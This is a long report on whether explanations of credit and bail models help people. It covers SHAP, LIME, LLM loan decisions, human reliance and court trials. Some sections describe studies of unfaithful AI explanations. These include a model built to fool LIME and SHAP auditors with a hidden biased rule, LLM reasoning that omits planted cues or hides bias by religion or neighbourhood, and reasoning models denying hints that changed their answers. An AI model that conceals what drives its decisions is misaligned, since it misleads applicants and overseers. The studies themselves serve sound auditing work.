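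Despite these results, Shapley values correctly divide up the difference from a reference. The mistake is to use them to predict the effect of a change. The same mistake is possible with an additive model, since an applicant who gets 0 points for card use can't tell from that which way the curve slopes, but the lender can show her the whole curve.

The reliable way to learn how changing an input affects a black box's output is to make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would usually show whether small changes to any of ten features matter, provided the model's output does not jump too abruptly. A bank can easily do this, but an applicant who cannot run the model depends on the bank to do it for her, which is one reason to give her a counterfactual.

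### Models built to fool the explanation

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered records, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that exploit this. These models apply a biased rule, for example one that depends on race, to records that look real, and a harmless rule to records that look artificial. LIME and SHAP then mostly describe the harmless rule, while real people get the biased one. *SHLIME* (2025) explores defenses against this attack, using data on COMPAS.

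An honest lender has no reason to build such a model, but a regulator trying to catch a dishonest lender can't rely on the lender's own explanations. Testing the model on real records is safer, because the biased rule has to affect real people to be of any use. ProPublica's count of false positives among black and white defendants was a test of this kind. A dishonest lender could also publish a readable model and use a different one, so an auditor would still have to check the real decisions.

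### Explanations that name the wrong feature

Rudin concludes that because a reader cannot tell which explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the black box either. This is a strong objection to surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate a black box, and to LIME, which fits a surrogate to a small neighbourhood. It is a weaker objection to exact Shapley values and counterfactuals, because they make true statements about the prediction being explained and don't try to reproduce the model's other predictions. They mislead people by leaving things out, which Rudin criticises separately.

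Her second point is that a surrogate can predict a model's output well and still be wrong about how the model works. In an invented example, a model flags anyone with more than three prior arrests and never uses race. It flags 40 of 50 black defendants and 10 of 50 white defendants. A surrogate that flags every black defendant and no white defendants would match the model in 80 of the 100 cases. But a black defendant given that rule as the explanation would think the model flagged him because of his race, when it had only counted his arrests.

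Rudin regards ProPublica's imitation of the COMPAS scores, in which race seemed to matter, as a real example of this. If the imitation gave too few points for being very young, it would have given more weight to race to compensate, because black defendants in these data tended to be younger. ProPublica therefore could not determine whether COMPAS uses race by imitating its scores. Because COMPAS is secret, the reporters also could not change a defendant's race and run the model again.

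Whether SHAP can make the same error depends on the version. In the version described above, switching race never changes the output of a model that ignores it, so race gets exactly zero. Another version fills in the unknown features with values typical of people who share the known ones. When a defendant is known to be black, this version fills in more arrests, which raises the score, so race gets some of the credit. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this version can give large attributions to irrelevant features. A judge who saw "race: +0.1" on a SHAP chart would need to know which version produced it.

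Rudin proposes calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The change would help with surrogates, because a trend linking race to high scores can be real even if the model never uses race.

### How much of the model does an explanation keep?

In September 2026 Selbæk and Hammer replied to Rudin. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they averaged each feature's attributions across people with similar values of that feature, which gave one curve per feature. For each new person, they then added up the values read from these curves, without any further fitting, and compared the total with the black box's output.

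Averaged over 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box, SHAP had an *R*² of 0.80 and LIME had 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects, which plot a feature's average effect, scored 0.70 and 0.71. When the researchers shuffled the SHAP curves, the score fell to −0.42, worse than always guessing the average, so the test responds to an explanation's content.

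The predictor Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt from SHAP also forecast the real outcomes almost as well as an additive model trained to do so. They conclude that an institution can keep the black box's extra accuracy and still convey nearly as much as a readable model would. This is a fair answer to the claim that explanations are too inaccurate to be useful, at least when people want a general picture of a model.

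It is a weaker answer for one refused applicant, as the two-factor example shows. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average risk is 0.3, and each factor raises the risk by 0.15 when present and lowers it by 0.15 when absent. Adding these effects gives:

| | Model | Rebuilt from average effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| One factor | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both factors | 0.7 | 0.6 |

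The *R*² is 0.82, close to SHAP's average in the study. Yet with a threshold of 0.25, the rebuilt predictor refuses everyone with only one factor, while the model accepts them. It would also wrongly imply that the applicant with both factors would still be refused after fixing one.

The lost part is the interaction between features, and Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation cannot score higher on their test for conveying it. They also point out that under certain conditions, summarising a black box with one curve per feature loses exactly what an additive model would have lost. But the black box still uses the interactions to make its decisions, so a person refused because of an interaction may get a summary that omits the deciding reason, whereas a person refused by an additive model can see everything that counted against her.

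The test also averages over many people, so it does not check whether any single person's explanation is right. An explanation spread over 40 features could score well even if nobody could understand it. None of the 13 datasets concerned credit or criminal justice. The researchers left out the German credit data because most of its columns were yes-or-no facts, and the test cannot distinguish between methods on such data. Many records about borrowers and defendants also consist largely of yes-or-no facts.

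## Can a language model that writes out its reasons do the job?

A large language model, such as GPT or Claude, can read a loan file or a case record and return a decision with a paragraph of reasons. A lender or court could let the language model decide, or it could keep an ordinary classifier and use the language model to put that classifier's reasons into plain words or to help build an interpretable model. Studies up to late 2026 give little support for letting a language model decide. On tables of facts about people, language models have mostly predicted worse than the best ordinary classifiers, and their written reasons often leave out something that changed the decision.

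### Accuracy on loans and fraud

Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 2,000 credit card clients, 442 of whom defaulted. They gave it each client's record and 12 labelled examples, and compared it with classifiers trained on 24,000 other clients. The approximate counts below follow from the rates they report:

| Model | AUC | Defaulters caught | People wrongly flagged |
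|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.79 | 165 | 82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 109 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 209 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given the forest's estimate | 0.78 | 217 | 170 |

Claude caught more defaulters than the forest, but it also flagged many more people. A lender could also flag more people with the forest by lowering its threshold, and the AUCs suggest that the forest would pick them more accurately. Adding Claude's estimate to the forest did not help, presumably because both used the same facts. The test may understate what Claude can do, since the researchers switched off its extended thinking and gave it only 12 examples, compared with 24,000 for the forest.

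AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models no examples in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*. On loans from the platform LendingClub, the models' AUCs were 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for boosted trees. In fraud detection, *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) reports that language models did substantially worse than a strong tabular method when prompted directly. They improved when the prompt contained similar past transactions and only a few informative features.

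Results can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), which covers recidivism, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was 34 percent with one prompt and 71 percent with another. Those figures are doubtful, because they don't match the counts of right and wrong predictions printed beside them. A loan applicant's wording may matter too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often when they were written in a formal tone.

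### Planting a cue

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers plant a cue that changes the answer and count how often the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
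4. Count how many of those cases include reasoning that acknowledges the cue.

If a cue changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 70 of them, the faithfulness rate is 70 percent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The reasoning mentioned the cue 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

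Young tested 12 open-weight models, the newest from early 2026, on 498 exam questions. The overall rate was 70 percent, ranging from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These higher figures are poor evidence of progress. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model, probably in part because Young's cues were more explicit. The rate also depends on the method of counting, since a second method put the overall rate at 83 percent for the same answers.

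The reasoning mentioned the cue 79 percent of the time when it was a stolen answer key, 54 percent when it was a professor's opinion, and 36 percent when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. A loan file could easily contain a similar cue, such as a note that a senior colleague had recommended refusal.

In a rougher keyword count, the cue appeared in about 88 percent of the reasoning traces but only 29 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. If a bank sent an applicant only the final answer, she could get an incomplete reason even though the bank's records contained the full one.

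*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a cue that influenced its answer, because a short account can leave something out and still describe steps the model took. But a refused applicant may want to challenge exactly what the account leaves out.

### The same debts, two decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect and checked whether the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion rather than a majority one. When the decision changed, the written reasons mentioned religion only 12 percent of the time.

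In one pair, the reasons for refusal described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the reasons for approval described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. An applicant who received the refusal would read a sensible paragraph about her debts and could not tell that the model had accepted the same debts in the other version. A scoring system with no term for religion could not respond to the sentence about religion.

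The 12 percent figure may make the reasons look somewhat worse than they were. It includes changes in both directions, so some may have been random, in which case the reasons did not need to mention religion.

AlMarri and colleagues compared models' statements about features with SHAP values. Gemma-2-9B wrote that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but its SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its predicted chance of repayment. The researchers estimated those values from only four random orders of the features per applicant, so part of the mismatch could be noise.

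### Differences between groups

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real mortgage applications that lenders had refused and gave four small open models two versions of each. One version had the actual neighbourhood, which was mainly black or Hispanic or had a large Asian population. The other had a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own finances were the same in both.

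Three of the models refused the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was for mainly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of the original applications but 34.0 percent of the same applications with a white neighbourhood.

Mistral-7B refused the original and altered applications at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of a New York application from a Hispanic neighbourhood, it listed "other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of the originals and 7.7 percent of the altered versions. An applicant can't check "other" the way she could check a claim about her income. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the files contained no credit history. An audit that compared only approval rates would miss both problems.

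Instructions to be fair did not reliably help. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The researchers made 60 comparisons, one for each model, state and minority group. "Other" appeared significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of them with no extra instruction, and in 35 with a general instruction against discrimination.

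The gaps might be smaller in practice. The files lacked credit scores and other facts that underwriters use, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a prompt format that did not match the models' training, and did not test large models.

Studies differ on which groups benefit. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that several open models recommended worse loan outcomes for minority applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. Arcuschin and colleagues detected race and gender effects that the models' written reasons did not mention, and these all favoured minorities and women. A lender therefore has to test its own model with its own prompt.

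The style of the reasons can also differ between demographic groups. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested five models on tasks that included credit and legal decisions, and found that the reasons varied between groups in length, tone and degree of hedging.

### A simulated appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the human judges had paid less attention to the law.

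This counts partly in the model's favour, because many people would want a judge to follow precedent and ignore sympathy. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that other leading models behaved similarly and that GPT did not favour the more sympathetic party in a second experiment either.

The reasons were less reliable than the decisions. The researchers also told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. According to *Judge AI* (2026), a later version of the paper, precedent then no longer had a strong effect on the decisions, but 89 percent of the written rationales still referred to it. A judge can discuss a precedent without following it, so these references were not necessarily false. But a defendant who read one of these opinions could easily think that precedent had decided the case.

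### Facts that no form records

The best argument for language models is that they can use information that a table leaves out. For example, a language model could read a loan applicant's signed contract for a better job when the lender's classifier has no feature for it.

*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) gives some evidence for this. In low-security correctional facilities, standard records predicted reoffending poorly, while measures that a language model extracted from exchanges between residents predicted it much better.

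General knowledge seems to add less. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model estimated defendants' risk of reoffending from standard records, and its estimates explained nothing that the records didn't already. As with Claude and the random forest, the language model had no new facts to add.

A language model can also answer follow-up questions. A refused applicant could ask whether her job contract affected the decision, or what would happen if she paid off a debt. But the answers need checking too. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models denied seeing hints that had demonstrably changed their answers. The bank could check a reply by altering the file and running the model again, as it would for a counterfactual explanation.

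An applicant might also argue with the decision. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which studies language models that evaluate other text, gives the example of someone appealing an automated moderation decision with a counterargument, perhaps written by another language model. If a model changed its decisions under pressure without new facts, persistent applicants would do better than equally deserving ones who gave up.

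### Putting another model's reasons into words

A lender can avoid some of these problems by letting an ordinary classifier decide and asking a language model only to word the reasons. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, gave three commercial models the ranked features behind loan predictions and asked them to repeat the ranking. The 3,000 outputs contained one mistake, which changed late payments in the past two years to the past two months. The task was easy because the models only had to copy a list.

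Without the ranking, the language models had to identify which four of the 24 features had mattered most. On average they got between 6 and 23 percent of the four right, depending on the language model and the credit model, compared with 17 percent for random picks. Two worked examples raised the best result to 52 percent. A bank that asked a language model why its classifier had refused someone, without supplying the ranking, would therefore often get a plausible but wrong list.

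Writing sentences is harder for a language model than copying a list. In one case that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* audits, a small model described three factors as raising an applicant's risk when the attributions showed them lowering it, even though the prompt had included the direction of each effect. A larger model might make fewer such mistakes, but the paper's proposal to check the text after the model has written it makes sense for a model of any size.

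*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes a payment-fraud system with such a check. The language model explains why one transaction scored higher than similar past ones, and a separate program compares its text with the recorded evidence before an analyst receives it. The check can catch text that departs from the evidence, but it can't correct a misleading SHAP value, such as one based on a badly chosen reference person.

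### Helping to build a readable model

A language model could also read documents and fill in features for an interpretable model. From the job contract, it might record "signed job offer: yes" and the new salary. A loan officer could check both entries against the contract, and the applicant could see how many points a scoring system gave each one. If the language model instead recorded "reliability: 3 out of 10", the applicant could still see how many points that rating received, but nobody could check how the model reached it.

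*Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) proposes adding rules from a language model to an existing fraud detector. The detector stays unchanged, and the operator can undo the addition. An analyst could read each rule and reject a bad one before it flagged anyone, but the rules would not make a black-box detector interpretable.

### Present use

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* acknowledged in June 2025 that lenders did not normally let language models make lending decisions directly. In August 2025, a survey of 106 US lenders for Zest AI, which sells lending software, found that 67 percent had carried out a generative AI strategy or would by 2026. This is weak evidence about whether language models make lending decisions, because such a strategy might involve only marketing or customer service. The legal studies above are experiments and do not show that courts have let language models make decisions.

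Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending*, an undated article from an analyst firm, describes most lenders as cautious. Its examples include a customer assistant at Rocket Mortgage and software that writes up a borrower's finances and risks and makes a recommendation. Such a recommendation could influence a loan even when an officer makes the final decision.

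## Do explanations help judges, lenders and investigators make fewer errors?

In most laboratory experiments, explanations have made people more likely to accept a model's advice without making their decisions more accurate. A few results from 2026 are more encouraging. The evidence about professionals comes from American courts, where risk scores have changed judges' decisions modestly and had little visible effect on crime. These studies compare judges who have a score with judges who don't, so they can't show whether a readable score works better than an opaque one.

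### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

An explanation can change how much a person says she trusts a model, how often she agrees with it, and how often she decides correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator reviews 100 claims with a fraud model that is right about 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 claims) | 60 | 64 |
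| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 claims) | 8 | 12 |
| Agrees with the model | 68 | 76 |
| Decides correctly | 72 | 72 |

The explanations led the decision-maker to follow the model in four cases where it was right and four where it was wrong. She agrees with it more often and may say she trusts it more, but she makes as many mistakes as she did without the explanations. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring people's performance and how well they recover from the model's errors, as well as their confidence and trust.

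### Showing people how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on readable models, in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight. Both versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

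In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people with the eight-feature black box did in theirs, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though their estimates for ordinary apartments would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

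The researchers also included an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Judging by the test statistics, the gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout.

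The later experiments fit that explanation. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before learning about the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms almost removed it.

These results suggest that showing people a readable model is not enough for them to catch its mistakes. However, the participants were lay people who were paid the same regardless of how well they did, and professionals might notice more. The researchers had also chosen the odd apartments because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. The readable model therefore helped the researchers, who studied it in advance, even though it hindered the participants, who used it on one case after another.

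### Explaining a black box's advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME identified as most important.

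On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw LIME's explanation reached 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, people did better with explanations even when the model was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easier to spot.

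Newer experiments have produced mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and accuracy did not improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable decline in people's ability to override wrong advice. This result runs counter to the usual pattern, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the gain starts at zero.

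The results may be mixed partly because only some explanations make an answer easier to check. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites evidence that people are more likely to use an explanation to verify advice if it is easy to take in. A reader can check a highlighted sentence in a beer review against the rest of the review. A judge who reads that three prior arrests raised a defendant's score can check the arrests, but not whether the defendant will reoffend.

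### When does a person add anything to a model?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

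The result depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two of the tasks in one experiment illustrate this:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
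| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a loan officer who is bad at predicting defaults may be unable to make good use of even an accurate explanation.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* to their earlier work. They used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This time, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone. The explanations may not have caused the larger gains, since those studies could differ from the others in many ways.

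Experiments closer to lending and criminal justice show similar gains over unaided people. In a study of loan defaults that Bansal and colleagues cite, people with a model and explanations closed 68 percent of the gap between unaided people and the model alone, so they would have done better by always following the model. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people relied more on a loan model when it expressed high confidence. Its participants had almost no experience of approving loans with AI, so professional lenders may behave differently.

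Green and Chen (2019) compared lay people's predictions of defendants' behaviour with and without a risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that seeing the score made people more accurate, but not as accurate as the score alone. It reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but it affected the two groups differently when defendants were high risk. In another laboratory study in the review, participants changed their predictions after seeing a score in only 7 percent of cases.

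### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, provided a recommendation and scores from the published Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at a randomly chosen half of first hearings after arrest. The official in charge could release a person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or require cash bail.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 early cases from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when the judge had it and 69.9 percent of the time when the judge didn't. The judge would therefore have made most of the matching decisions without the recommendation, which changed only a small share of decisions.

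Counting mistakes is harder because of the selective labels problem: nobody sees how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment helps because the two halves of the trial should contain about the same number of people who would commit no offence if given a signature bond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half has 1,000 people, and that 600 in the first half and 580 in the second receive signature bonds and commit no offence. Then about 20 more of these harmless people must have faced cash bail in the second half. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

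They also estimated that a court that always followed the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. These were interim data, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people with the second-highest score for new criminal activity, 45 percent received signature bonds when the PSA was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. But among all people in the trial, 28 percent of those in the PSA group and 27 percent of those in the other group committed a new offence before their case ended, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial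 fairness also did not differ significantly between the groups.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail seemed to make little difference, since they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of people. If that estimate is right, even a perfect and perfectly explained score could have prevented few offences. The trial shows that publishing a formula is not enough to improve results, but it can't show whether a secret formula that produced the same scores would have done worse.

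### When judges depart from the score

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below and just above the score at which the recommendation changed. The two groups were nearly identical in risk, so a difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

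Judges still used a lot of discretion. Fewer than half of the offenders whom the tool recommended for alternatives to prison received one. Total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Many of the departures involved young defendants. Youth raises a risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed it fully. A study that scored judges only on predicting reoffending would count this leniency as error. But the judges may have understood the risk and thought a 19-year-old less to blame, a disagreement that a clearer explanation of the score would not remove.

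Other departures from an algorithm's recommendations look like mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they did, 90 percent performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overruled 12 percent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

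The better judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence or other aggravating circumstances. These facts resemble Meehl's broken leg. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The study covered only 62 judges and did not test whether a readable score would help others notice the facts that the better judges used.

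In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge made fewer mistakes than the PSA would have made alone. This does not necessarily conflict with the findings above, because the courts, algorithms and comparisons were different. The Dane County result also depends on how much weight one gives to unnecessary bail. If a false positive matters far less than a false negative, the data no longer clearly favour the judge.

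### Why courts differ from laboratories

A participant in an experiment usually sees the same facts as the model and has one goal, to predict correctly. A judge also hears from lawyers, may know things that no database records, and in sentencing must consider blame and deterrence as well as risk. A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent if it made the release decisions, but actual judges can ignore an algorithm, for good or bad reasons.

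Judges also have incentives that online workers lack. Albright studied bail decisions in which only some judges' cases came with a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that this happened even though the predictions of risk had not changed. The reason may be that judges who release someone can point to the recommendation if things go wrong. Such judges would be counted as agreeing with the tool, but they might not trust or understand it.

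Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain people just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. The higher stakes made the judges more cautious but not noticeably better at using the algorithm.

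Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the research so far that judges rely too much on risk tools. They also describe an earlier review of 22 observational studies that found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Lenders and fraud investigators may not behave like judges. A loan officer who handles dozens of similar files a day and whose manager questions every override might have much more reason to accept the score.

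### Designs that might reduce over-reliance

An institution could ask officials to record a provisional decision before they see the score. The third apartment experiment supports this, although this step only removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights and did not make people more accurate than the model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used a similar procedure for loans, in which people judged each application alone and could then revise their answer. The records also let a lender count how often the model changed an officer's mind and how often the change was right. But the procedure takes extra time, and an official may stick to a poor first guess.

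Warnings about unusual cases are easier to provide. A lender could flag an applicant whose combination of income, debt and age rarely appears in the training data, as the researchers flagged the extra bathrooms in the apartment experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's weights until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

Bansal and colleagues explained the model's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they could not always work out the right answer themselves.

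Some researchers have tried showing advice only in selected cases. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people first predicted a defendant's risk, and the system then decided whether to show them the algorithm's estimate. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Wisconsin data to work out when a judge should see the PSA, and found that showing it was worthwhile only for people with relatively high scores and a warning for violence. They estimated that this policy would prevent about one mistake in every 100 cases, compared with never showing the PSA.

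## Do reasons help people overturn wrong decisions?

Reasons can help a person spot a mistake in a decision about her, but she still has to prove the mistake and get someone to correct it. Explanations of a black box rarely prove that a particular decision was wrong. An error in her record is much better evidence, but even that doesn't always lead to a correction. Few studies have measured whether reasons change who appeals or who wins.

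### Changing the facts or challenging the decision

Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision later. For example, a borrower who is refused a loan might accept the refusal, pay off a debt and apply again. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong to get it reversed, as when the borrower argues that the bank should have approved her first application.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a borrower needs different information to contest a refusal than to qualify next time. Advice on qualifying, known as recourse, leaves out her race and age because she can't change them. But if she wants to contest the refusal, "you would have been accepted if you were white" may be the most useful thing she could learn. The lender loses little by telling her how to qualify next time, but it may face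 a complaint or a lawsuit if it helps her find its mistakes.

### Three decisions about one applicant

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge whether a decision is wrong by comparing it with two ideal decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank lends only if the chance of repayment is above 90 percent. One applicant would in fact repay, and 93 percent of all people who share her true features repay. But the bank's file wrongly lists a missed payment, and its model estimates her chance of repayment at 85 percent.

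| Decision | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y*: whether she would repay | Lend |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > τ: the true probability, given her true features | Lend |
| Actual | *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ: the model's estimate, given the recorded features | Refuse |

Here τ (tau) is the bank's threshold, *x* is her true features, and *x̃* is the recorded ones. The refusal is wrong by both standards. If only 80 percent of people like her repaid, the refusal would be epistemically correct even though she would have repaid. The bank accepted some mistakes of that kind when it chose its threshold.

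"Correct" here means correct by the bank's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the standards themselves, such as that the threshold is too strict or that the model discriminates. Even so, it is hard for an applicant to show that a decision was wrong, because nobody can observe the true probability or know in advance whether she would repay.

### What a strange explanation proves

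Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations of a black box, even combined with sound common sense, show only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. In one example, a deep decision tree trained on German loan data refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs near one case, also gave a larger loan a positive weight.

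If two applications that differ by 38 should get the same decision, as common sense suggests, then the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. Suppose that each person's true chance of repayment equals his score, that the bank should lend above 0.5, and that a faulty model doubles low scores. The bank refuses a person who scores 0.20, because the model estimates 0.40, and accepts a person who scores 0.26, because the model estimates 0.52. The first person has found a real fault in the model, but the bank should have refused both people.

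LIME proves even less about whether a decision was wrong. If it fits the model closely and shows that an effect runs in the wrong direction, some of the model's probabilities must be wrong, but they may still be on the correct side of the threshold. For example, suppose the model's estimates fall from 0.9 to 0.7 over a range of applicants while the true probability of repayment rises from 0.55 to 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank would be right to lend to everybody in that range.

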